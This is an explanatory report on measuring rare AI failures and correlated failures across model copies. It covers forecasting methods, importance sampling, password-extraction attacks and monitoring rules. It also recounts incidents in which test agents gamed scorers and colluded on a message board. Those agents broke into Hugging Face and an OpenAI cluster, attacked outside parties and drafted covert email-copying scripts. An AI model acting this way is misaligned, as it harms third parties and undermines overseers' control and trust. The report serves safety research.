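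A separate experiment covered harmful choices by the model itself. The researchers generated 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives a model, such as to act as a medical or sales assistant. For each prompt, they measured how likely Claude 3.5 Sonnet was to choose the harmful answer to multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere.

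For comparison, they made forecasts with a simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten. The errors below are in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| What they forecast | Average error, line | Average error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a specific harmful sentence, worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
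| Share of queries above a risk threshold, harmful keyword | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Chance of at least one harmful sentence, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Probability of a bad choice, worst system prompt | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Share of system prompts that cause a bad choice | 1.05 | 4.1 |

The line did better in every row. But an average error of 1.7 means the forecast for the worst query was typically off by a factor of 50. The researchers also report that 72% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by an average factor of at least about 3,000. Those misses matter less than they seem to, because the probability of one exact sentence is usually tiny and the model could give the same instructions in many other words.

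A smaller and more realistic experiment allowed for other wordings. The researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether each answer contained a revealing keyword. The average error for the worst query fell to 0.17, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.5. In 75% of cases, the forecasts were right about whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of its attempts.

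The method's forecast for the worst query was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for forecasts based on a bell curve. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release a model that needs more work. Since 34% is still a high rate, developers who rely on this method should add a safety margin to its forecasts.

The scatter arises partly because there are only ten scores, and the highest depends on which queries happen to be in the test set. In the worked example, if the one-in-1,000 query had scored 0.05% instead of 0.1%, the forecast for one in 100,000 would fall from 2% to 0.6%. If it had scored 0.2%, the forecast would rise to 6%. Fitting the line to ten points instead of two makes it steadier, but a small error near the end of the line still grows as the line is extended.

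All the models in these experiments date from 2024, and the researchers say the larger sets were at most three orders of magnitude bigger than the test sets. They think the method could extend to billions of queries with only slightly more extrapolation. That seems optimistic, because going from 1,000 queries to a billion takes six orders of magnitude, twice as many as they checked, and the line would have to stay straight over that whole range.

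Researchers also tested the forecasts on a practical decision. A tester with a fixed budget had to choose between a cheap model that writes many attack prompts and an expensive one that writes fewer but better ones. The forecasts picked the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the option that won more often. They were right 79% of the time when one option was more than 100 times better, so they help with large differences but add little when the options are close.

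### A kind of input that the test set lacks

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. Even if that is true, a small test set can miss a rare kind of query. Suppose one help-desk query in 20,000 includes a pasted email, and each such query makes the model fail half the time. A test set of 1,000 has about a 5% chance of containing even one. The other 95% of test sets would give the forecast from the worked example, a 2% failure rate for the worst of 100,000 queries. But 100,000 queries would contain about five with pasted emails, so the real rate for the worst query would be 50%.

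*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analyses this weakness by dividing the forecast's error into three main parts. The first is noise from having few scores, which usually makes the forecast too high when the line is fitted to the top ten. This may explain why only a third of the worst-query forecasts in the 2025 experiments were too low. The second is curvature, since the true scores may bend away from the line in either direction. The third is a missing kind of input, which makes the forecast too low. Fitting the line differently cannot fix this if the model's scores on common inputs carry little information about its scores on rare ones.

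They then took prompts labelled as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. They tested eleven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters (adjustable weights). The forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven.

One example used 250 prompts to forecast the worst result among 2,050 others for the smallest Qwen3 model. The forecast was too low by a factor of about 60 (1.8 orders of magnitude), although the larger set was only eight times as big. The example was chosen to show a large error, so it is not typical. Still, eleven out of eleven is unlikely to be chance, even if related models share some weaknesses. The result covers one collection of prompts and one mild kind of failure, so it does not show that forecasts of dangerous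 behaviour are always too low, but a developer should not count on the noise to provide a safety margin.

### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During extra training, they repeatedly split a large pool of inputs at random into a small set, which represents the test, and a large set, which represents deployment. They use the small set to forecast the highest scores in the large set, then adjust the model's weights to reduce the forecast's error.

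A model can become more predictable by becoming worse. If the forecast is too low, raising the risk on ordinary inputs would reduce the error. This happened when the researchers trained a model without any protection against it. The squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a bad output rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. Their main method therefore blocks any part of an adjustment that would raise a risk score.

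The researchers tested it in a game in which a small language model had to keep a password secret. Most prompts were moderately clever attempts to extract the password, but about one in 300 was a much stronger attack that they had optimised against this model. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained no strong attack, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one.

On passwords that were not part of the training, the method reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, so the typical error shrank roughly eightfold. Ordinary safety training, which only lowers the risk scores, reduced the squared error less than sixfold. Both kinds of training made the worst leak far less likely. In a second experiment, an agent had to cross a grid while avoiding traps. There the method improved the forecast by a factor of about 14, no more than ordinary training did. It did better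 than ordinary training only after the researchers applied a simple correction to the forecasts of both agents.

They also developed a version that changes the model as little as possible. On the toxic WildChat prompts, it reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 groups of prompts. Their first attempts to use the main method on these prompts had ruined the model's replies.

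The largest model the researchers trained had 8 billion parameters. More fundamentally, the training needs examples of the rare inputs. The password model learned from sets that included strong attacks, and the researchers tested it on new passwords with the same kinds of attack. A developer who has never thought of pasted emails would have none in the training sets either. Someone who already has a deployment-sized set of inputs can look up the worst score without forecasting it. The researchers expect their method to be most useful when a developer needs many forecasts from small test sets, such as one for each new group of tasks after release.

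The researchers also point out that when developers train a model to lower a score, the score can stop measuring what they care about. The password score covered only the first token of the reply, so the model could have learned to leak the password a few words later. To check, the researchers sampled 8,064 longer replies from a model with 4 billion parameters. Before training, the model leaked the password in 388 of them, and 170 of those leaks came after the first token. After training, it leaked the password in none.

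### Making a rare event common

Extrapolation doesn't require observing a failure. Importance sampling, which engineers use to simulate dangerous lane changes, instead deliberately produces more failures and corrects for this with weights. If input x has probability p(x) in ordinary use and q(x) in a test mix chosen to produce more failures, each failure on x in the test mix counts as p(x)/q(x) of a failure.

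In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried this on very small models. These had one, two or four layers, the successive stages that process text, while large models have dozens. The inputs were strings of random tokens, such as "She screamed:" followed by random capital letters and punctuation. A model "failed" when its top choice for the next token was one particular token. The models always gave their top choice, so all the randomness came from the inputs.

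To learn the true probabilities, the researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs of each type. They selected tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, then allowed each estimation method only about 65,000 runs. Plain sampling would almost always miss such a token in that many runs.

The researchers built the altered mix of inputs in two ways. The first calculates how much each input token pushes the model towards the target and makes helpful tokens more common. It treats tokens separately, so it misses cases where two tokens matter only in combination. The second takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring changes that push the model towards the target. The first, simpler method did better on the smallest models, and the random walk did better on the larger ones.

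The researchers also tried a method that splits the model's internal state on each input into two parts and treats the parts as independent, which doesn't require searching for failures. Pairing every first part with every second part turns 65,000 real cases into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. This method did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling.

Wu and Hilton remain interested in such methods because importance sampling fails when nobody can find a bad input. Their example is a model that calculates SHA-256, a standard function that scrambles any input into a 256-bit number. No known search can find an input that gives a chosen number, so importance sampling would return zero. But the probability of getting that number is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. A dishonest model could pose a similar problem if it behaved badly only after seeing a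 hard-to-guess sign that testing was over.

### Multilevel splitting

Testers can also estimate the probability of a rare failure in stages, using a method called multilevel splitting. A probability of one in a billion, for example, is the product of nine one-in-ten probabilities. A tester starts with, say, 1,000 random cases and scores how close each one comes to failure. The tester keeps the 100 closest, copies them until there are 1,000 again, and changes each copy slightly at random, rejecting any change that drops its score below the lowest of those 100. Repeating this moves the cases closer to failure. If they reach it after nine rounds, the estimate is one in a billion, from thousands of cases instead of billions.

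This is awkward for text, because there may be no small change to a prompt that raises its score slightly. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) therefore applies the method to the numbers inside the model just before it chooses a token, which can change by any amount. The score is the gap between the target token and the highest-ranked other token, and a failure occurs when the target ranks first.

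Parulekar and Liu used the same small models, inputs and range of probabilities as Wu and Hilton, but importance sampling looks much worse in their comparison. For the rarest tokens, it often found no input that produced the token and gave an estimate of zero. Wu and Hilton got the same zeros in 2024, but they adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which replaced the zeros with small positive numbers. Parulekar and Liu are right to object to this adjustment, because nobody has the true probabilities outside an experiment. An estimate of zero is also very misleading, because it looks like proof that the model is safe.

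The best method depends on whether overestimates or underestimates are worse. When the two counted about equally, multilevel splitting was the most accurate for the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied for the two-layer model. When underestimates counted much more, the method that recombines internal states did better because it tends to estimate too high. A developer might reasonably prefer that bias for a catastrophic failure, although an estimate that is always far too high would be useless for making decisions.

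A sampler that works inside the model can reach internal states that no real text produces. It also relies on a fitted guess about how those states vary, and that guess was clearly wrong for some inputs. Even the "true" probabilities are unreliable when they are very small. If an output has a one-in-a-billion probability, 4.3 billion runs are expected to produce it only about four times, so the reference value could easily be half or double the real one.

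### Rare outputs from one fixed input

The small-model experiments so far ignore the random choice of tokens. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) study only this randomness in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They fix the input and estimate how often the model's sampling leads to a given event.

Researchers train a copy of the model to produce a rare failure more often. They then sample answers from the copy and weight each one by how likely the original model was to write it, relative to the copy. Suppose the original fails once in a million answers and the copy once in ten. In 128 samples from the copy, the failure might occur 13 times. If each of those 13 answers is 100,000 times more likely from the copy than from the original, each counts as 1/100,000, and the original's estimated failure rate is 13/128 × 1/100,000, or about one in a million.

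A model can usually reach the same event by many routes, and estimates can be too low if the training makes only some of them more common. If the training misses one of two equally likely routes, nearly every estimate will be half the true value. If the neglected route accounts for 99% of the probability, nearly every estimate will be 100 times too low. The error would not show in the samples, since they would agree with each other. To discourage the copy from neglecting routes, Yang and colleagues penalise it for moving too far from the original, and they adjust the penalty during training. They acknowledge that this cannot guarantee that the copy covers routes nobody has observed.

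The researchers tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and Gemma-2, with about 2.6 billion. In most of the events, a certain token appeared somewhere in a short passage. The researchers chose these events because they could calculate the true probability precisely, even at one in a billion. The table gives GPT-2 Small's results for events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in 10 million. The researchers aimed to get 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the true probability.

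| Length of passage | Samples needed, plain sampling | Samples needed, trained copy | Saving in computing, including training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 87 million | 349 | 1,750 times |
| 50 tokens | 92 million | 1,103 | 949 times |

These very large savings shrink when the event is more complicated. For three given words in any order, with a probability of about four in a million, the method reduced computing by a factor of only 11. For a more common set of three words, which appears once in 150 passages, the method took about 150 times as much computing as plain sampling, because training the copy takes far more computing than sampling until the words appear.

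### How far these models are from deployed agents

| Study | Source of randomness | Largest model | Rarest events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Inputs | 4 layers | One in a billion |
| Parulekar and Liu | Inputs | 4 layers | One in a billion |
| Yang and colleagues | Outputs | 2.6 billion parameters | One in a billion |

The events in these experiments stand in for real failures. A developer could simply filter out a single forbidden token, as Wu and Hilton point out. The failures that worry people involve long sequences, such as an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes a database. An agent also reads web pages, files and the results of its own commands, so its inputs are nothing like independent random tokens. Parulekar and Liu describe deployment safety as the motivation for their work and do not present it as something their experiments establish.

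Longer outputs alone make importance sampling harder, because the weight of a sample is a product of one ratio per token. Suppose the trained copy makes each token 5% more or less likely than the original, in a random direction. Over 50 tokens, these differences mostly cancel, and the weights typically vary by a factor of about 1.4. Over 10,000 tokens, which an agent can easily write during one task, they vary by a factor of about 130, and a few samples with very large weights dominate the estimate.

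The training also needs a signal that the copy is getting closer to the event. Yang and colleagues suggest using the probability of a step that the failure requires. For the deleted database, that step could be the agent writing a delete command. Many of the resulting samples would be harmless because the agent would lack the necessary permissions, but these would receive no weight. This approach looks workable when the developer already knows what the failure would involve.

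Researchers can study more realistic failures if they accept less certainty about the right answer. Yang and colleagues describe a 2026 method from Angell and others for estimating how often a model gives an answer that another model judges harmful. For probabilities around one in 10,000, the method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling. These failures are much closer to real use, but they are also far more common. Checking the method on one-in-a-billion events would take around 100 billion samples.

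Schwarzer and Niekum raise a different objection to importance sampling. It works by causing many failures, and deliberately causing severe ones may be dangerous even during a test. This hardly matters if the failure is printing a rude word, but testers of an agent with access to real tools would need confidence that nothing could leave the test environment, and that containment can also fail.

### What questionnaires leave out

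All these methods estimate how often a chosen behaviour occurs, so their accuracy is limited by how well that behaviour is measured. The forecasts of power-seeking and self-copying used answers to multiple-choice questions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, argue that such answers are poor evidence of what an agent built on the same model would do.

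A question about a situation leaves out much of what an agent in that situation would have to do. In one question, the model learns in a few sentences that the company will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and it must say whether it would. An agent in that situation would find the news in one email among lunch plans, a fire safety policy and gossip about rival companies. Nobody would point out the opportunity or list the options. The agent would have to notice the relevant facts, connect them and carry out a plan with real tools over many steps. The question also assumes that the model can predict its own behaviour and will report it accurately.

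They add that a test of safety must cover behaviour broadly, especially since a few departures from good behaviour can matter a great deal. This makes the problem worse for rare failures. If a model answers 1,000 scenario questions safely, the 3/n bound limits its rate of bad answers to such questions to about 0.3%. The bound does not apply to the agent's rate of bad actions, because the 1,000 questions were not a sample of the agent's work. Jones and colleagues concede part of this, noting that answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect behaviour on more open-ended prompts.

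Questionnaires still have some use even if this argument is right. When a model often says it would copy itself, testers have good reason to look more closely, whatever it would do in practice. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call their case preliminary and accept that the question is open. Testers could settle much of it by giving agents realistic versions of the same situations and comparing the results. But a realistic test takes much longer than a single question, so testers can run fewer of them and are less likely to find rare failures.

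### Putting the estimates into a risk assessment

Developers can use evaluations in a safety case, which Schwarzer and Niekum describe as a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A model's estimated failure rate can be only part of that argument, because other safeguards may catch a failure. Probabilistic risk assessment can combine the failure rate with the effect of those safeguards, and the event tree from the nuclear example works for an agent too.

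Suppose a company's agent carries out 10 million tasks a year, and in one task in a million it tries to delete data it should keep. A second model checks every command and misses one bad command in 100. Backups fail to restore the data one time in 100.

| Stage | Calculation | Times per year |
|---|---|---|
| Agent tries to delete the data | 10 million × 1/1,000,000 | 10 |
| Checking model misses it | 10 × 1/100 | 0.1 |
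| Backup also fails | 0.1 × 1/100 | 0.001 |

By this calculation, the company would permanently lose data about once in 1,000 years. Each row has a weakness that the field's methods only partly address. If the rate of attempts comes from a forecast that is too low by a factor of 50, the average error for harmful sentences, the loss would instead occur about once in 20 years. The tree also covers only deletion. It needs separate branches for an agent that leaks the data and one that corrupts it slowly enough to spoil the backups, and estimating known failures won't reveal that these branches are missing.

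Multiplying the rows also assumes that the agent and the checking model fail independently. If both are versions of the same model, they have probably learned some of the same mistakes, and a web page with hidden instructions might cause both to fail. Suppose one attempt in ten has a cause that always makes the checking model fail too. The expected number of missed commands then rises from 0.1 to 1.09 a year, and the company loses data about once every 92 years instead of once every 1,000.

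Parulekar and Liu recommend treating their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not guarantees, which seems right for the whole calculation. The figure of 92 years is of little use, but a comparison between safeguards can hold even if the estimated attempt rate is wrong. If the company used a very different checking model and cut the shared failures from one attempt in ten to one in 100, it would lose data less than a fifth as often, whether the agent made ten attempts a year or 500.

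## How one AI failure can become many

Suppose a thousand copies of a model work side by side, and each fails on one occasion in 1,000. On average, one copy fails per occasion, whether or not the failures are linked. If the failures are independent, ten or more copies fail together only about once in nine million occasions. If the copies always fail together, all thousand fail on one occasion in 1,000 and none fail on the other 999.

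| Share of failures with a shared cause | Average failures per occasion | Chance that at least one copy fails | Chance that all 1,000 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 63% | Practically zero |
| 10% | 1 | 59% | One in 10,000 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.1% | One in 1,000 |

The middle row is the hardest to recognise. With one occasion a day, a company would see about one failure a day for an average of 27 years before every copy failed at once. Until then, its records would look much like those of a company whose copies never fail together. Testing a single copy would not reveal the links between copies, because that copy fails once in 1,000 occasions in every row.

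AI failures can become linked because the copies are identical, because different models have learned the same mistakes, or because agents influence one another.

### Identical cars in a power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and stranded many of Waymo's driverless taxis. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes the city's gridlock mainly to the size of the power cut and the number of dead traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dead light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but occasionally a car sends a request for a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go.

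According to Waymo's account, quoted by Stanford CIS, its cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead traffic lights that day, but their requests for confirmation arrived in a "concentrated spike". This created a backlog that left some cars waiting for an answer.

Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose the remote staff can answer four requests a minute and normally receive two, so nobody waits. If requests rise to six a minute, even though each car is as cautious as before, the queue grows by two a minute. After an hour it holds 120 requests, and a new one waits half an hour.

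Asking for help was sensible for any one car, but the cars shared a rule about when to ask and a limited number of people to answer. They did not pass an error to each other, and some may not have made one. Some cars then blocked one another, and Stanford CIS points out that staff could then have to free them in a particular order. That is difficult for a system that handles each car separately.

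Waymo's figure of 7,000 includes only successful crossings, so it doesn't give a failure rate. Even one stuck car for every hundred successful crossings would have meant about 70 stuck cars in the same city on the same day. In California Insider's *Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stopped, Blocked Roads During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), Koopman considered a worse case, an earthquake. He expected thousands of robotaxis to block the roads when ambulances and fire engines would need them.

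### Different models, similar mistakes

A company can try to avoid linked failures by using models from several developers, which helps less if those models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and Garg, 2025) compared more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a task screening job applicants. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

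If two models both get a four-option question wrong and each picks among the three wrong answers at random, they would agree a third of the time. Suppose a company asks two models every question and sends any disagreement to a person. When both models are wrong, the person would see 67% of cases if the errors were random, but only 40% at the measured rate of agreement.

Models agreed more often if they had the same developer or a similar internal design. But the more accurate models tended to make the same errors even when their developers and internal designs were different. This matters because a company looking for a second model will probably choose an accurate one.

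Some of the models' agreement on wrong answers must come from the questions, since one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, hard inputs likewise explained some of the failures that the students' programs shared. The cause hardly matters to a company that needs a backup, because a second model that makes the same errors is little help either way. However, multiple-choice answers are weak evidence of how AI agents behave.

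Many companies don't have even this much variety. Over 80% of deployments depend on just three model providers, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on insuring AI agents (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026).

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, though nobody had told them to. The agents were supposed to work alone, without internet access, on a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a piece of software set up for the test and retrieve a hidden answer.

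*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) traces the agents' cooperation to May, when OpenAI was training the model that later led the attack. An agent needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note in a shared service asking other agents for the file. Other agents found such notes and wrote their own, and they came to use the service as a message board.

| Date in 2026 | Agents | People |
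|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One leaves a note asking for a missing file | |
| Late May | Others exchange notes, and some reach the internet | An OpenAI team notices some of this activity |
| 27 June | They use the board during an ExploitGym test | Staff investigate an alert and decide not to stop the test |
| 4–8 July | Their heavy use brings down the shared service | OpenAI rebuilds it, which also erases the board, and resumes testing |
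| 8 July | They set up a new board | |
| 11–13 July | They break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 19–20 July | They gain control of an OpenAI research cluster | OpenAI stops the test and connects it with Hugging Face |

Unsolved tasks played a large part. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. The agents rarely gave up, and those allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board.

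The fullest account of the agents’ behaviour comes from three outside researchers, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the new board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

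The agents' early messages were mostly questions and requests for help, but later they mostly shared ideas for cheating, along with tools, passwords and assignments. One agent handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Some agents risked ruining their own task to run experiments whose results might help the rest.

Most of the agents had already found the correct answer by cheating. They had read that the scorer would also check how they found it, so they looked for a way to fool that check. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about the scorer, whereas OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were found, so the attack could not have improved any agent's score. The attack gave the agents access to 41 Hugging Face servers, some internal data and four private collections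 of code.

The agents influenced each other strongly. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. Many recognised that the attack was outside their task. One hesitated to run unauthorised code until another agent wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part.

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so the 1,200 on the board were at most about 6% of them. Testing each agent alone could have measured how often an agent starts looking for a way to cheat, but not how often it joins a group that has already found a way. But most agents on the board were there to cheat in the first place, so the 90% doesn't measure the chance that an ordinary agent would join.

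OpenAI did not stop the attack. Many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, including those of all the main coordinators the investigators identified. The investigators don't know why. The agents had learned little about the scorer. Hugging Face cut off the remaining runs on 13 July. OpenAI discovered what had happened a week later, after its agents had turned to OpenAI's own systems.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already failed to act on several signs of agents leaving their test environments. When the shared service failed in early July, staff repaired it and restarted the tests, much as people take fewer precautions after a near miss. The leaders in charge of the response did not understand why the message board mattered.

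Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI models, which they call often unreliable, to read the records. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although they say it disclosed any important removals. Their agreement with the company also ruled out investigating whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.

### Were these edge cases?

OpenAI's technical report calls the attack an "outlier scenario", caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. Some evidence supports this. The main model was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, and it ran without the safeguards that customers' agents have. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its products could make such break-ins more than 100 times rarer.

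However, the same report describes each ingredient as fairly common. It says that all current leading models sometimes cheat to earn a reward. OpenAI trains its models to be persistent, and it has so many training tasks that it struggles to keep broken ones out. Cheating and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication both became more frequent during training that contributed to the main model, partly because they earned rewards. Microsoft's gateway servers also failed when conditions that were each normal occurred together.

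The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident later that month. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI ran seven models on two simulated computer networks, 122 times in total. In 10 of these runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

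AISI's totals imply very different rates for different models.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The 44 clean runs are compatible with a rate of up to 7%, by the 3/n bound. The overall rate is 8%, and if the runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be from 4% to 15%. But the uncertainty is larger because the runs were not fully independent: one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

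AISI had created unusual conditions. It gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. Nobody was watching the runs live. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. OpenAI adds that the prompt listed which systems were in scope but did not explain how agents could use the internet.

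The 19 unsanctioned actions may have been edge cases. Most came from a single line of activity by one agent, and AISI has seen no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing. But they may also have been what capable agents often do with a hard task and few limits. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, called the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under those conditions. AISI says its settings were common practice in such evaluations, and that some agents overstepped even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

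Other AISI tests support the second reading. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model AISI tested for cheating cheated at least some of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Cheating meant doing something prohibited or out of scope to complete the task, and most of it was presumably far milder than attacking a stranger.

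Counts of incidents are harder to interpret. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026*, lists five cases disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents at major developers, including faked results. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November. The state counted at least 80 losses of control, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026). Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, writes that companies and researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents.

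These counts differ so much because they measure different things. Estimating how common the behaviour is would also require the number of runs in which it could have occurred. Still, the counts make it hard to treat the Hugging Face incident as isolated. According to Inc. Russia (2026), OpenAI itself said in reply to the lawsuit that such risks arise at every major developer.

Agents overstep fairly often when they have a hard or impossible task, time and few restrictions, and testers create those conditions on purpose. A break-in by 700 cooperating agents needed more than those conditions and may well be rare. The impossible tasks were not an edge case in the narrow sense of a situation that is both rare and poorly prepared for, because a fifth of the test's tasks were ones that no model had solved.

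None of this gives a rate for ordinary use. If 8% of runs went wrong and normal safeguards made that 100 times rarer, 800 in every million comparable tasks would still go wrong. But most customers don't ask an agent to break into anything, so few of their tasks are comparable.

### Fewer incidents per use, larger possible losses

AI agents can cause more incidents even as their failure rate falls, if the number of tasks they carry out grows fast enough. Suppose agents carry out a million tasks in one year and cause 100 incidents. If they carry out ten million tasks the next year and the rate per task halves, they will cause 500 incidents.

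Trout and colleagues argue that individual uses of AI are getting safer while the worst possible loss grows. Tests show steady gains in models' accuracy, honesty and harmlessness. As models become more capable, companies trust them with more serious work, but the models' consistency is improving more slowly than their abilities. The examples in their report range from a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025 and 2026.

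The first half of this argument is plausible, but counting incidents per use is difficult because many incidents stay private. California alleges that OpenAI notified dozens of organisations that its agents had got into their systems, and that most of these cases had not become public. If companies disclose more after a scandal, the rate will appear to rise even if agents behave no worse. It will appear to fall if usage grows faster than press coverage of incidents.

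The examples are also weak evidence for the second half. A lawsuit is an accusation, and the largest loss on record tends to grow with the number of incidents even if the technology stays the same. For example, if losses ten times as large are ten times as rare, five times as many incidents make the typical worst loss five times as large. But a larger loss is just as expensive for a company or an insurer whether it comes from riskier agents or from more of them.

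The dependence on three providers is a better reason to worry about very large losses, because a defect at one of them could affect thousands of companies on the same day. An insurer can use its premiums to cover a thousand unrelated fires spread over a year, but not a thousand on one afternoon. Trout and colleagues describe a scenario, not a forecast, in which a catastrophe does $100 billion in direct damage and costs the economy several trillion after insurers withdraw their cover.

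Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, and other contributors to the report work for insurers such as QBE and Generali. They benefit if customers see AI risk as serious but insurable. Contributors from OpenAI and Anthropic benefit if customers see AI as a maturing technology. Only Trout endorses the whole report, so its claims don't represent the view of every contributor or employer.

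Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warns in IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The article also reports the US homeland security secretary's suggestion that superintelligence might be behind the outages of November 2026, including Microsoft's. Officials and the companies involved have reported no evidence of malicious activity.

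### Repairing every copy at once

Identical copies of a model have a big advantage, which is that engineers can correct them all with one update. If a thousand employees share a bad habit, someone has to retrain each of them. After the power cut, Waymo said it would improve how its software handles such events, and Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) describes the change as fleet-wide. A failure that hits every copy is also easier to notice than one that affects a different copy each day.

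This argument is strong when the first failure does limited harm and has a clear cause, but it doesn't apply when the first failure is already a disaster. An update can also carry a new defect to every copy, as CrowdStrike's did.

In July, after the shared service failed, OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it knew about. Within days, agents had set up another message board and reached the internet again. The repair changed the service but not the model, which OpenAI had trained while agents were using the first board. Engineers can close a security hole for every agent at once, but to change a learned tendency, they have to retrain the model and check that the tendency is gone.

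Withdrawing all the copies took time too. OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs shortly after the alert on 19 July, and by 23 July its staff had reported that all work with that family of models had stopped, but on 29 July they found another version still in use. This happened within a single company, with models it had never released. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot update or withdraw the copies other people have downloaded.

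Training against one problem may cause another. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* reports an incident, disclosed by OpenAI on 18 November, in which an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. OpenAI suspected that this behaviour came from training meant to help models resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read.

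### Pauses, monitoring and staged release

In August, OpenAI paused part of its training, for models it intended to release, and used the time to strengthen its security. On 26 August, it wrote that its largest planned training run was still on hold and that some research was slowly restarting under new controls. A pause prevents incidents only in work that is stopped, so any lasting benefit depends on what engineers change before they restart.

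OpenAI's main change was to require automatic monitoring of its more capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools during evaluations or this kind of training. A severe alert goes to a staff member, who should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

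That claim is weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. A monitor adjusted to find one attack may still miss a different one. Detection was also only part of the problem, since staff got an alert on 27 June and let the test continue. The 30-minute rule addresses that mistake more directly, but it will work only if staff still follow it after many false alarms.

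AISI's experience also shows why early detection matters. It stopped all its runs within an hour of the alert on 28 July, but the unsanctioned activity had begun three days earlier. AISI has since promised live monitoring, narrower internet access and checks that each task has a permitted solution.

Staged release would not have prevented either incident, because both happened during testing. The main model in the Hugging Face attack had no customers. Testing a model that can attack outside systems already exposes those systems to risk, so developers have to contain the model before they test whether it needs containment.

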